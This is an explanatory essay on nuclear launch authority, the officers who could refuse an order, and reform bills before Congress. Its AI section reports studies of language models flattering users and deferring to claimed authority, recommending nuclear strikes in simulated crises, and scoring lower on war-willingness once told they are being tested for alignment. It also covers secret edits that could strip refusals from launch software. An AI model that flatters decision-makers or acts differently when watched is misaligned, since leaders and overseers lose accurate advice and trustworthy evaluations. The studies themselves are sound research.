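Bruce Blair wrote that Bill Clinton and his defence secretary, William Perry, quietly withdrew most of these permissions around 1993, though they left the launch codes spread among military command posts. The government didn't publicly confirm that pre-delegation had existed until 1998, when officials told The Washington Post that some elements of it remained. In 2016 an advisory board to the State Department wrote that there was "no pre-delegation of release authority", but added that plans for when leaders can't be reached might be an exception, which is the one case in which the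 permission would matter. Other countries are even less open. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham writes that China plans to send teams to deliver launch orders by hand if communications fail. Those teams could hardly reach a submarine at sea, so she can't rule out that its captain has permission in advance.

A leader who fears the armed forces has a good reason not to give generals authority to launch in advance, because it would make them more dangerous in a coup. A leader who has appointed a loyalist and trusts that commander completely may be more willing to do so, and then there would be no order from the leader for anyone to question.

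Trump raised a version of this problem in July 2026, when he claimed to have left orders to attack Iran if it assassinated him. He mentioned missiles, which the United States had already used many times in the war, and did not explicitly threaten to use nuclear weapons. Garrett Graff, a journalist who has written about American plans for surviving a nuclear war, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune (2026) that there was good reason to doubt such orders would be legal. Authority over nuclear weapons would pass immediately to the vice president, who would have to decide. An officer with instructions from a dead president would therefore have a simple reason not to follow them, as long as the officer could reach the new president.

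## What changes when AI systems advise leaders or replace staff?

Purges and loyalty tests change who holds the posts in a chain of command. AI could change what those people know, because software that filters warning data and intelligence affects whether an officer can recognise a bad order. Software that drafts options or advises the leader could affect whether the leader gives such an order. Automating officers' work could also remove people who would have refused to carry it out.

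Armed forces have begun to adopt language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let the American military use its model, Grok, in classified systems. The Asser Institute's announcement of *Digital Yes-Men* says the Dutch army is developing its own chatbot, DefGPT. No government has announced that a language model takes part in nuclear launches, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

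### Sorting attacks from false alarms

AI could probably help most by explaining false alarms quickly. In several past cases, the people watching the screens lacked an explanation that somebody else already had. Norway had announced its 1995 rocket launch, and the Soviet radar commander who set off an alarm in 1978 knew he was running a training program. Software that compared every detection with announced launches, exercises and equipment tests could find such explanations in seconds. This would be most useful in the first ten minutes or so, when American staff have satellite data but no radar data yet.

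The software could also make unexpected mistakes, because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack and developers would have to train it on missile tests and simulations. The software could also weaken the American practice of checking satellite data against radar. If each source wrongly indicated an attack on one occasion in 1,000, independently of the other, both would be wrong on one occasion in a million. If a single AI program interpreted both sources, and misread both together on one occasion in 10,000, false alarms that passed the check would be about 100 times as common. Using separate programs for satellites and radar would reduce this danger, provided they didn't share flaws.

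Officers may also find it harder to doubt a computer than a colleague. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) includes among the reasons people defer to machines a belief that the results rest on hard science and a fear that the machine will outsmart them. Stanislav Petrov could compare his computer's alarm with a satellite image that showed no launch, but an officer who sees only "attack, 98% certain" has no other evidence to compare it with.

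People with doubts may not get the time AI saves. Johnson expects AI to speed up warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide, even if it gives commanders a clearer picture. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to the Congressional Research Service. Faster analysis helps an officer who wants to check a warning, but the officer has less time to do so if leaders also decide faster.

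AI could also make intelligence reports easier to slant. A human analyst who estimates whether North Korea is about to attack may be afraid of losing their job, while an AI system has no job to lose. But a government that wants slanted reports from human analysts has to pressure many people, and some of them may resign or talk to Congress. With AI, a few people could slant every report by changing the system's instructions, and the officers who read the reports might never find out.

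### Why language models agree with their users

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this training can teach a model to agree. In an experiment described by Stanford University (2026), people discussed their personal conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot. They found its answers more trustworthy, said they were more likely to use it again, and became more convinced that they were right.

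Human yes-men have to guess what the boss thinks, but people often tell a chatbot their opinion in the question itself. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots in September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Models released since 2024 showed no clear trend towards more or less sycophancy.

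The advice was still useful. Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest or share money, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for each person's initial leaning than against it. Yet among people who initially leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot made more similar choices than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

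People probably learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery, as a president can allow for advisers who hide their objections. But when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people's choices were no closer together than without any chatbot. The benefit was also smaller for people who rarely used AI. A leader who doesn't know that the software flatters would need somebody to point it out, and McDermott (2026) argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that personalist leaders surround themselves with loyalists instead of people who understand new technology.

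A president's rank could make an AI adviser more sycophantic. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical exam questions, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When the hint came from a first-year medical student, it had almost no effect. When the same hint came from a qualified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34%. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger models also generally give way more often when the user claims more expertise. For GPT-5.4, a more recent model, claimed expertise mattered mainly when the model was already uncertain. Advice on a nuclear strike would involve uncertainty, because nobody can be certain how an enemy would respond.

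It is hard to predict from these tests how a military version would behave. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared four models in their consumer apps with the versions that companies sell to software developers. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, but not always. In one test, which described the same quarrel from each person's side, DeepSeek's model told both people they were right 82% of the time in the developer version and 43% in the app. Companies give the two versions different instructions, and a defence ministry would add its own.

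None of these experiments tested whether a model would agree with a president who wanted a nuclear strike. In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) discusses sycophantic military AI directly and argues that developers can't eliminate sycophancy, so armed forces must also train the people who use these systems.

Even so, AI could give a president advice that officials are afraid to give. An aide could ask a model for the best case against a strike, or ask how many North Korean missiles would survive one, leaving out what the president believes so that it doesn't influence the answer. This helps only if someone wants the answer, and Johnson doubts that new technology will make leaders seek a wider range of opinions. Asking five copies of one model would also differ from asking five advisers, because the copies would probably make the same mistakes.

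### What models choose in simulated nuclear crises

The most widely reported experiment, in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each of the 329 turns, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the rules occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one.

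Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and 17% of those without one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. If time pressure does have this effect, it matters a great deal for a launch decision, which a president may have less than ten minutes to make.

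The game's rules explain some of the violence. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so using nuclear weapons was often a good move. A real leader would also have to consider the people who would die. All three models are now out of date, and 21 games is a small sample. Payne (2026) still calls the results "sobering" in *Shall we play a game?*, his own summary of the study.

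A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend what a country should do in 151 scenarios, about half of them crises that could escalate, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23% of answers.

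The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is for single answers and the second is for whole games. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the way each side responded to the other.

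Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times and found that the answers were inconsistent. All five agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% the model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An official who wanted support for a strike could therefore repeat the question until the model recommended one, then show the president only that answer. A model that recommends a nuclear option 15% of the time has a 56% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

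Only one of these studies told the models what their leaders wanted. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose leadership "expects you to WIN" against a country without nuclear weapons. In one scenario, the nuclear-armed country was already winning and did not need to launch. Four models still recommended a launch every time when asked in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese.

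This is weak evidence of sycophancy, because Touchent didn't test a version in which the leaders didn't say they wanted to win. The scenario also ruled out retaliation and presented the decision as a board game, because some models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. But the results show that an adviser's recommendation could depend on which model the government bought and which language it used.

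### Machines in place of people who could refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and any of those people might refuse. If machines can do the work, a ruler needs fewer people, so fewer can refuse. This is a serious worry about armies and police forces, which need thousands of people. Whether it matters for nuclear weapons is less clear, because a launch already needs so few.

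The table shows how much automation could change the chance of stopping an order if each person has an independent 10% chance of refusing and nobody can replace a person who refuses.

| Jobs that machines take over | Chance of stopping the order now | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All the American missile crews | Practically zero | Zero |
| Three of the four people who must act on a submarine | 34% | 10% |
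| The one war room post that everything depends on, if there is such a post | 10% | Zero |
| 20 of the 30 people needed to bring a warhead out of storage and use it | 96% | 65% |

Automating the missile crews would make little difference, since they already have almost no chance of stopping a launch by refusing. It wouldn't need modern AI either, because decades ago the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that can launch missiles without their crews. Automation would matter more on submarines, in the war room and in countries that store warheads separately from missiles.

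Modern AI could also take over work that requires judgement. The officer who takes the president's call can ask why the president wants a strike. If a machine checked the code and sent the message instead, that conversation would not happen, even if people still turned the keys in the missile fields. If AI could also design a new strike option in minutes, planners and lawyers would have little time to object, and an erratic president could get an unusual strike almost as quickly as a prepared one.

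Automation elsewhere could make a ruler more willing to give the order. In the earlier calculation, a ruler who would lose nine times as much from a refused order as he would gain from a successful one should hold back if the chance of refusal is above 10%. Much of that loss comes from the risk that the army then turns against him. If automated security forces kept him in power anyway, and so reduced the loss to the size of the gain, he should hold back only above 50%.

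### Could software reject an unlawful order?

One reply is that governments could build software that refuses unlawful orders. Such software wouldn't fear a court-martial or want a promotion. It could also be more effective than human crews, because missile crews that all used the same software would refuse together.

Software would work best for rules that a machine can check. For example, it could refuse to send a launch message unless a lawyer and the defence secretary had joined the conference, or unless sensors had detected an attack. But whether a strike is necessary and proportionate depends on facts such as what an enemy intends, and the software would get most of those facts from the president's officials. If the officials wrongly reported that North Korea was about to attack, they could mislead the software as easily as they could mislead a colonel.

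It would also be hard to know beforehand whether the software would refuse an unlawful order. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average score was 20.7. When he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, every model's score fell, and the average dropped to 7.3. A model that refuses an unlawful order in an obvious test might therefore not refuse the same order in a crisis, though the result doesn't prove that the models were hiding anything.

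The hardest problem is who controls the software. A president who wants obedient officers has to find and replace those who might refuse, one at a time, and other people notice, but a few technicians could remove every refusal from software in a single change, perhaps in secret. Congress could require several independent people to approve any change, but that safeguard would depend on whether those people would refuse a president's request. Software that refused by mistake would also be dangerous, because an enemy who knew how to trigger a refusal could attack without fear of retaliation.

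### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's launch systems to check compliance. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some commitment of this kind. The exceptions were Israel and North Korea, and North Korean law provides for an automatic strike.

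Congress went further than Biden and Xi by covering the people who carry out an order as well as the president who gives it. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". According to the Congressional Research Service, the safeguards listed include checking that messages come from the command authorities and "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. But the section is a statement of policy, and it doesn't specify how many people must act or what they must know.

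These promises deal mainly with the danger that a machine will start a nuclear war without a human decision, and do much less about a human who makes a terrible decision. If a president ordered an unlawful strike and machines did everything else, that would still be consistent with Biden and Xi's agreement, because a human would have controlled the decision. The American law would require some human action after the president's order, but one officer pressing a button might be enough.

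Having a human in the loop means only that somebody has to act. That person can refuse only if they also have time to think, information that doesn't all come from the same software, and the authority to stop the process. They also need a reason to think the order is wrong and the courage to act on it. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a message that a computer has marked as valid and lawful has almost none of these. In Milgram's experiments, almost everyone kept taking part to the end when someone else gave the shocks. An officer who only approves what a machine has prepared might find it just as easy to go along.

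## Should officers be the safeguard, and what could take their place?

Even if a law keeps people in the launch process, specialists disagree about whether those people should ever stop a president. Some think trained officers are the best protection available. Others think that an army able to overrule its elected leader is dangerous in itself, and that Congress and other institutions should restrain a president instead. A third group would stop giving the decision to one person, so that subordinates don't have to undo that person's mistake.

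### Relying on officers

Officers are already well placed to be the safeguard because they hold the launch codes, the order needs their cooperation, and they can act within minutes, while Congress and the courts can't. Generals Kehler and Hyten both said in 2017 that they would refuse an illegal order, and neither needed a new law to do so.

The threat of prosecution has also become a weaker restraint on presidents since the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. United States that they have absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Starting from that ruling, Ghiotto (2025) writes in *(Un)lawful Orders* that, as a matter of principle, the military should be the final check on a president who uses it for criminal ends. The ruling does not protect officers, so they still have reason to worry about prosecution when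 a president may not.

Defenders of the present system also argue that changing it could do harm. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) credits the system with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. But that argument is about deterring enemies, and the absence of nuclear use over that period is not evidence that officers would stop a president.

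Officers may be a useful check, but it is much harder to argue that they are a sufficient one. A president might be able to bypass the generals who have promised to refuse. Blair thought even senior advisers were badly placed to "improvise extra-legal measures" against a misguided order, because the forces could carry out a prepared option within a few minutes.

### The danger of a military veto

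Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) argue in *Who Checks the President?* that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public are responsible for checking contentious policies, and the military is not. In a Lawfare discussion, Kori Schake, a scholar of civil-military relations, offered a test of civilian control: "will the military carry out policies they advise against?" A military that refuses to carry out a nuclear strike it advised against might also refuse when a president wants to end a war the generals would like to continue.

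General Milley's conduct in January 2021, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, shows how a veto over nuclear launches could extend to other military orders. According to the book *Peril*, he told Nancy Pelosi that procedures would prevent a president from ordering a launch "illegally, immorally, unethically", and told war room staff to involve him in any order for military action, nuclear or not. Dehn (2022), in *The Good Officer*, finds these assurances much broader than the chairman's legal authority, which is to advise. Milley described his role more narrowly to the Senate. But a power to block any order they thought immoral would let generals stop almost any war.

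Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, accept that refusing a reckless order may look desirable, but think it would severely damage civilian control. They also consider disobedience unreliable without clear legal backing. VanLandingham (2026) gives one reason for this in *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs*. Soldiers can fight in an unconstitutional war without becoming criminals, because killing enemy troops remains lawful. An officer who obeys an order to join such a war therefore faces no penalty, while one who refuses will get little help from the courts. In 2016 a federal court rejected an Army captain's challenge to the campaign against Islamic State, finding "no right, let alone a duty" to disobey merely because Congress might not have authorised it.

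VanLandingham still expects generals to resist if nobody else does, because they know more than lower-ranking troops and can object while a war is being prepared, but a nuclear strike that is already prepared doesn't give them that time. Her point about criminal liability is also weaker for nuclear weapons, because destroying a city could be a crime even in a properly declared war.

The worry about military vetoes is most convincing for policies that voters can later reverse, which a nuclear war is not. But a general permission to disobey on moral grounds would be a poor remedy, because nobody could limit it to the one case where almost everyone would welcome disobedience.

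Congress tried to restrain a president in June 2026 by voting to end the war with Iran, 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate. *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran* (Murray, 2026) reports that this was the first time in the conflict that both chambers had done so. In a July letter published by the campaign group Demand Progress (2026), a coalition called it the first successful use of the War Powers Act's procedure for ending hostilities in the law's 53 years, but said that the administration was escalating the war instead of complying.

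The Steady State and Curlee (2026) write in *Hold Fast* that the resolution did not carry the force of law and that American troops were still dying months later. They contrast this with the Supreme Court's refusal in December 2025 to let the president send National Guard troops into Chicago. Courts had time to hear that case, but they would have no time to hear one during a launch.

Congress and the officers could work together. A statute could state in advance which nuclear orders are unlawful, and officers could apply it, much as they already check the president's code. They would then be enforcing an elected branch's decision instead of imposing their own. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues for legislating now rather than expecting the military to ignore a lawful launch order.

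### Taking the decision away from one person

*The President's Weapon*, an essay on Bunk, says that nearly every president has had moments of instability and perhaps impaired judgement. The launch procedure makes no allowance for this. Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly that Cold War planners had chosen "to assume sane leadership at the top". A 2021 expert proposal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the president's sole authority "both risky and unnecessary".

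A shared decision is attractive because it can stop a launch without anyone having to disobey an order. Suppose a president has a 1 in 200 chance of ordering an unjustified first strike during a term. If a second person must agree, and would agree to such a strike one time in ten, the risk of a strike falls to 1 in 2,000. A loyalist who would agree nine times in ten would reduce it only to about 1 in 220, so who must agree matters at least as much as how many people must agree.

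Some people want nobody to have the power to launch nuclear weapons. The campaign Back from the Brink supports resolutions in both chambers of Congress that urge the United States to lead in eliminating them. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat with a narrower bill, replies that there is no global consensus on how to disarm. He cites China's growing arsenal and the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American nuclear forces, in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* (Peters, 2026).

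### Approval by Congress

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in January 2025. It would bar federal spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Congress last declared war in 1942, so in practice the bill would nearly ban first use.

A spending ban would be a legal barrier rather than a physical one, because the government has already bought the missiles and paid the crews. When the president called, the officer in the war room would only need to check whether the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally and, if not, whether Congress had authorised a US nuclear strike. The officer could answer both questions without estimating casualties or guessing what North Korea intends.

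That would change the officer's legal risks. In the earlier example, the risk of punishment was 40% for refusing and 10% for obeying. Suppose a clear statute made it 95% likely that a court would find the order unlawful, and 60% likely that it would also find that the officer should have known. The risk would then be 5% for refusing and 60% for obeying. Missile crews would gain less, because they would know whether Congress had declared war but not whether an enemy had attacked ten minutes ago.

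The bill's definition of first use covers any nuclear attack made before the two officials confirm that "there has been a nuclear strike". This causes two problems. Read strictly, the bill would forbid launch under attack, because the enemy's missiles would not have landed yet. And if an attack killed both officials, retaliation would count as first use until somebody with their authority confirmed what had happened. Congress could fix both problems by adding a few words.

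The bill's findings state that officers "must carry out" a president's nuclear order in accordance with their obligations under military law. Its sponsors are evidently not counting on officers to refuse, but if a president ignored the ban, the bill would depend on someone in the war room declining to send the message.

An earlier version of the bill had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, according to *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, which opposes such limits. The current Senate bill began with six co-sponsors and was still in the Foreign Relations Committee in June 2026. The House version was in committee in July with only Democratic support, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview*. Markey also drafted the same restriction as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026.

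### Certification by the president's own officials

Peters introduced *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act* in May 2025. Before a first strike, the defence secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The leaders would get no vote. The certification would come after the president chose an option and before the war room sent the launch message. The bill doesn't require anyone to show the war room the certificate, so the officer on duty would have to ask for it.

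The bill's timing rule is also loose. It requires certification "not more than 7 days before" a strike, so the secretary could sign a minute before the launch, or on Monday for a strike on Saturday. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, misstates the rule as requiring certification at least seven days before a strike, which would rule out a sudden one.

Certification would not apply in a war that Congress had declared, in response to a nuclear attack, or in a "launch-on-warning scenario". The last exception covers the detection of any missile on course to hit the United States or a listed ally, whether or not the missile is nuclear. The bill also does not require the American strike to be against the country that fired the missile. In the North Korean example, one conventional missile heading for South Korea would exempt the president from certification. Limiting the exception to suspected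 nuclear attacks, and to strikes on the attacker, would close most of this gap.

The bill had 22 sponsors by February 2026. In April, Representative Gabe Vasquez's office announced that he supported the bill as a way to prevent nuclear escalation of the Iran war. In June, PolicySoup still listed the bill as in committee, again with only Democratic support.

Betts and Waxman proposed a stronger version in 2017. The defence secretary or a designee would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general or a designee would certify that it was legal. The requirement would not apply under enemy attack. The two certifications would also guard against hackers, or an unhinged military aide carrying the nuclear football, because a false order would have to get past more people. Congress would not have to settle when presidents may order a nuclear strike on their own authority,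 since the attorney general would judge each case.

They would prefer the executive branch to adopt the procedure itself, with a statute as the fallback. The statute is clearly better for the danger considered here, because a president can cancel an internal procedure before giving the order.

### A second official's consent

Certification covers only whether an order is genuine and lawful, so a secretary who thought a lawful strike would be catastrophic would have no formal ground for refusing to sign. A rule requiring a second official's consent would let that official refuse because they thought the strike was a bad idea.

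*Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, argues that only requiring the president to consult others would be too weak, and favours requiring the president, the vice president and the defence secretary all to agree to a launch. The vice president is a good choice in one respect, because the president can't dismiss an elected official. The Speaker of the House would be more independent and might belong to the other party, but giving a member of Congress a share of military command would invite a constitutional challenge.

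Blair credited the present procedure with keeping launch authority out of the military's hands. Requiring a civilian co-signer would preserve that, unlike giving a general a veto.

Engineers could make the equipment require the second official's consent by giving that official part of the code needed for a launch message. Officers would then not need courage to enforce the rule. But the equipment would need a way to release the weapons without that code after an attack, and whoever controlled that exception could use it to bypass the second official. A written rule alone is easier to ignore but less likely to block retaliation by mistake.

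### Ending launch under attack

Giving up launch under attack would address a different danger, that a false alarm could rush a president into launching. War room officers would still report incoming missiles, but nobody would ask the president to decide before they landed. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* argues that policy on nuclear use is still based on Cold War thinking, and that this increases the risk of a mistake. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack, but the option remains.

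Dumbacher describes a less drastic proposal in which the president would "decide under attack". The president would choose to retaliate while the missiles were in the air, but order the military to wait until a set hour, leaving time to cancel if the warning proved false. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this because it creates problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies. An enemy might hope to destroy the command system during the wait.

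Neither change would stop the strike in the North Korean example, where no missile is in the air, but both could help limit first use indirectly. Peters needed a launch-on-warning exception because the United States keeps the option of firing on warning. If the United States gave up that option, Congress could write a certification law without an exception that a president could exploit.

### If the officials are loyalists or can't be reached

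| Proposal | If the officials are loyalists | If nobody can reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by Congress | A loyal majority could authorise a strike, but only by voting | No first strike |
| Certification by the defence secretary | The secretary signs, or the president appoints someone who will | No first strike unless an exception applies |
| Certification by the defence secretary and attorney general | Both probably sign | Their designees can sign |
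| Consent of the vice president and defence secretary | Both may agree, though the president can't dismiss the vice president | No first strike |
| No launch under attack | A president could still abandon the policy | More time to find them |

Officials who can't be reached are a smaller problem than sycophantic ones. A missing official would normally delay a first strike, and a delay is rarely dangerous when no attack is under way. Peters adds that the defence secretary "will almost certainly be reachable" in a crisis.

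Appointing loyalists weakens these proposals much more. In the North Korean example, the defence secretary already agrees with the president, so Peters's bill would not stop the strike, and Betts and Waxman's procedure would depend entirely on the attorney general, whom the president can also dismiss. As with Russia's nuclear briefcases, requiring two officials adds little protection if the president chose both for their loyalty.

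Certification by loyalists could even make an unlawful launch more likely, because a certificate would reassure the officers who receive the order. Suppose that without a certificate, the war room would refuse an unlawful first strike 20% of the time, and with one only 5% of the time. Suppose also that it would always refuse if the law required a certificate and none came. If the certifying official refuses with probability s, the chance of stopping the order is

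s + (1 − s) × 5%

A secretary who refused half of such orders would raise the chance of stopping one from 20% to about 53%. A loyalist who refused 5% of them would lower it to about 10%. The law would help only if the secretary refused at least 16% of the time. These figures are invented, but any rule that asks a president's appointee to vouch for the president could make such an order harder to stop.

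Signing the certificate might make some loyalists more careful. It would put the secretary's name on the decision in a document sent to leaders of both parties, and the secretary doesn't share the president's immunity. Congress could strengthen this effect by requiring written legal reasoning and stating that a certificate doesn't relieve officers of their existing duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order.

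Requiring Congress to approve a launch is the strongest alternative. The president can't replace members of Congress, and a colonel can check whether Congress has voted. The requirement would still fail if officials falsely confirmed a nuclear attack, but they would have to deceive war room staff who watch for attacks themselves, which is harder than misleading them about an enemy's plans.

### Constitutional power, deterrence and delay

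Opponents argue that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so Congress can't give part of that command to someone else. One reply is that sole authority comes largely from policy tradition, as Knight-Boyle notes, and that no clause of the Constitution mentions it. Congress also has the power to declare war and fund the forces. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) argues that Congress may set rules for nuclear use, and that ensuring proper deliberation requires a statute. Betts and Waxman defend certification as a way to ensure that the forces properly carry out the president's commands.

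Their defence works well for checking that an order is genuine, but less well when an official tells the president that a real order is illegal. Congress's constitutional case is strongest before a war, when a first strike would start one. It is weaker after Congress has declared war, because choosing weapons then looks more like ordinary command. No court has ruled on either kind of limit, and none could do so during a launch. A president who rejected the statute could get a supporting opinion from the Justice Department, and the colonel would have to choose between the statute and the opinion.

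The objection about deterrence is that the threat of first use protects allies, and enemies will doubt that threat if a launch needs several people's approval. Betts and Waxman acknowledge that American and NATO strategy has always kept the option of first use. Dumbacher reports that allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain committed to using its own against enemies who inflict extreme damage.

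How much a new rule would weaken deterrence depends on which strikes it blocks. Suppose an enemy would lose 20 times as much from an American nuclear strike as it would gain from invading an ally. If the enemy weighs only gains and losses, the threat deters it when the chance of a strike is above 5%. Suppose that chance is now 20%. If certification would block one such strike in ten, the chance would fall to 18%, which is still enough to deter the enemy. If Markey and Lieu's bill became law and Congress would approve only one such strike in five, the chance would fall to 4%, and the threat would no longer be enough by itself. Certification would therefore weaken deterrence little, provided that sensible officials would approve the strikes that allies rely on. The bill could weaken it more, though American conventional forces would still deter, as would the threat of nuclear retaliation if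 the enemy used nuclear weapons first.

Delay is the easiest objection to answer. Reformers argue, according to *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, that both congressional approval and shared decisions within the executive would leave the president free to respond to an attack. The hard case is an enemy who seems about to launch. Peters's bill would require a call to the defence secretary, which might take minutes. Markey and Lieu's would bar a nuclear strike in that case unless Congress had already authorised it, but the president could still order a conventional one. Peters concedes that critics who fear constraining a president and those who find his exception too generous both have valid points, because any limit trades speed against restraint.

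### What the public and the troops think

Polling that Dumbacher cites found that 61% of Americans in 2023 were uncomfortable with the president having sole authority to use nuclear weapons. That doesn't mean they support a particular bill, and probably few people have considered who should share the decision.

People with military experience also seem doubtful about sole authority. In a survey of 750 veterans and serving personnel that UMass Amherst reported in June 2025, 32% said the president should continue to have unilateral authority. Another 47% wanted to permit nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances", and 21% wanted never to permit it. These answers combine who should decide with when nuclear weapons may be used. Someone could want strict limits and still think one person should apply them, so 32% may understate support for sole authority.

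Among survey respondents who favoured limits, 62% would allow nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans, and 44% would require a second authority to approve their use. If only the 47% who chose limited use were asked this question, about a fifth of the whole sample wanted a second authority. Restricting when a president may strike was more popular than requiring a second approval, which fits Markey and Lieu's approach better than Peters's.

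Support for sole authority fell by ten points during the survey, as Israel and then the United States bombed Iran. Each of the survey's three phases had about 250 people, so the sampling error on the change would be roughly eight to ten points, which makes the fall barely distinguishable from chance. Support for limits was also higher than in a similar survey in July 2024.

Organised pressure on Congress has grown since then. On 7 April, the day President Trump threatened Iran's "whole civilization", the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) called for urgent intervention. By November, more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

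The bills don't yet have enough votes to become law over a veto. A president would probably veto any of them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If as many members voted as did on the Iran resolution, supporters would need 282 votes in the House, 67 more than that resolution got, and 66 in the Senate, 16 more than it got. The bills also have little time left, because any that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
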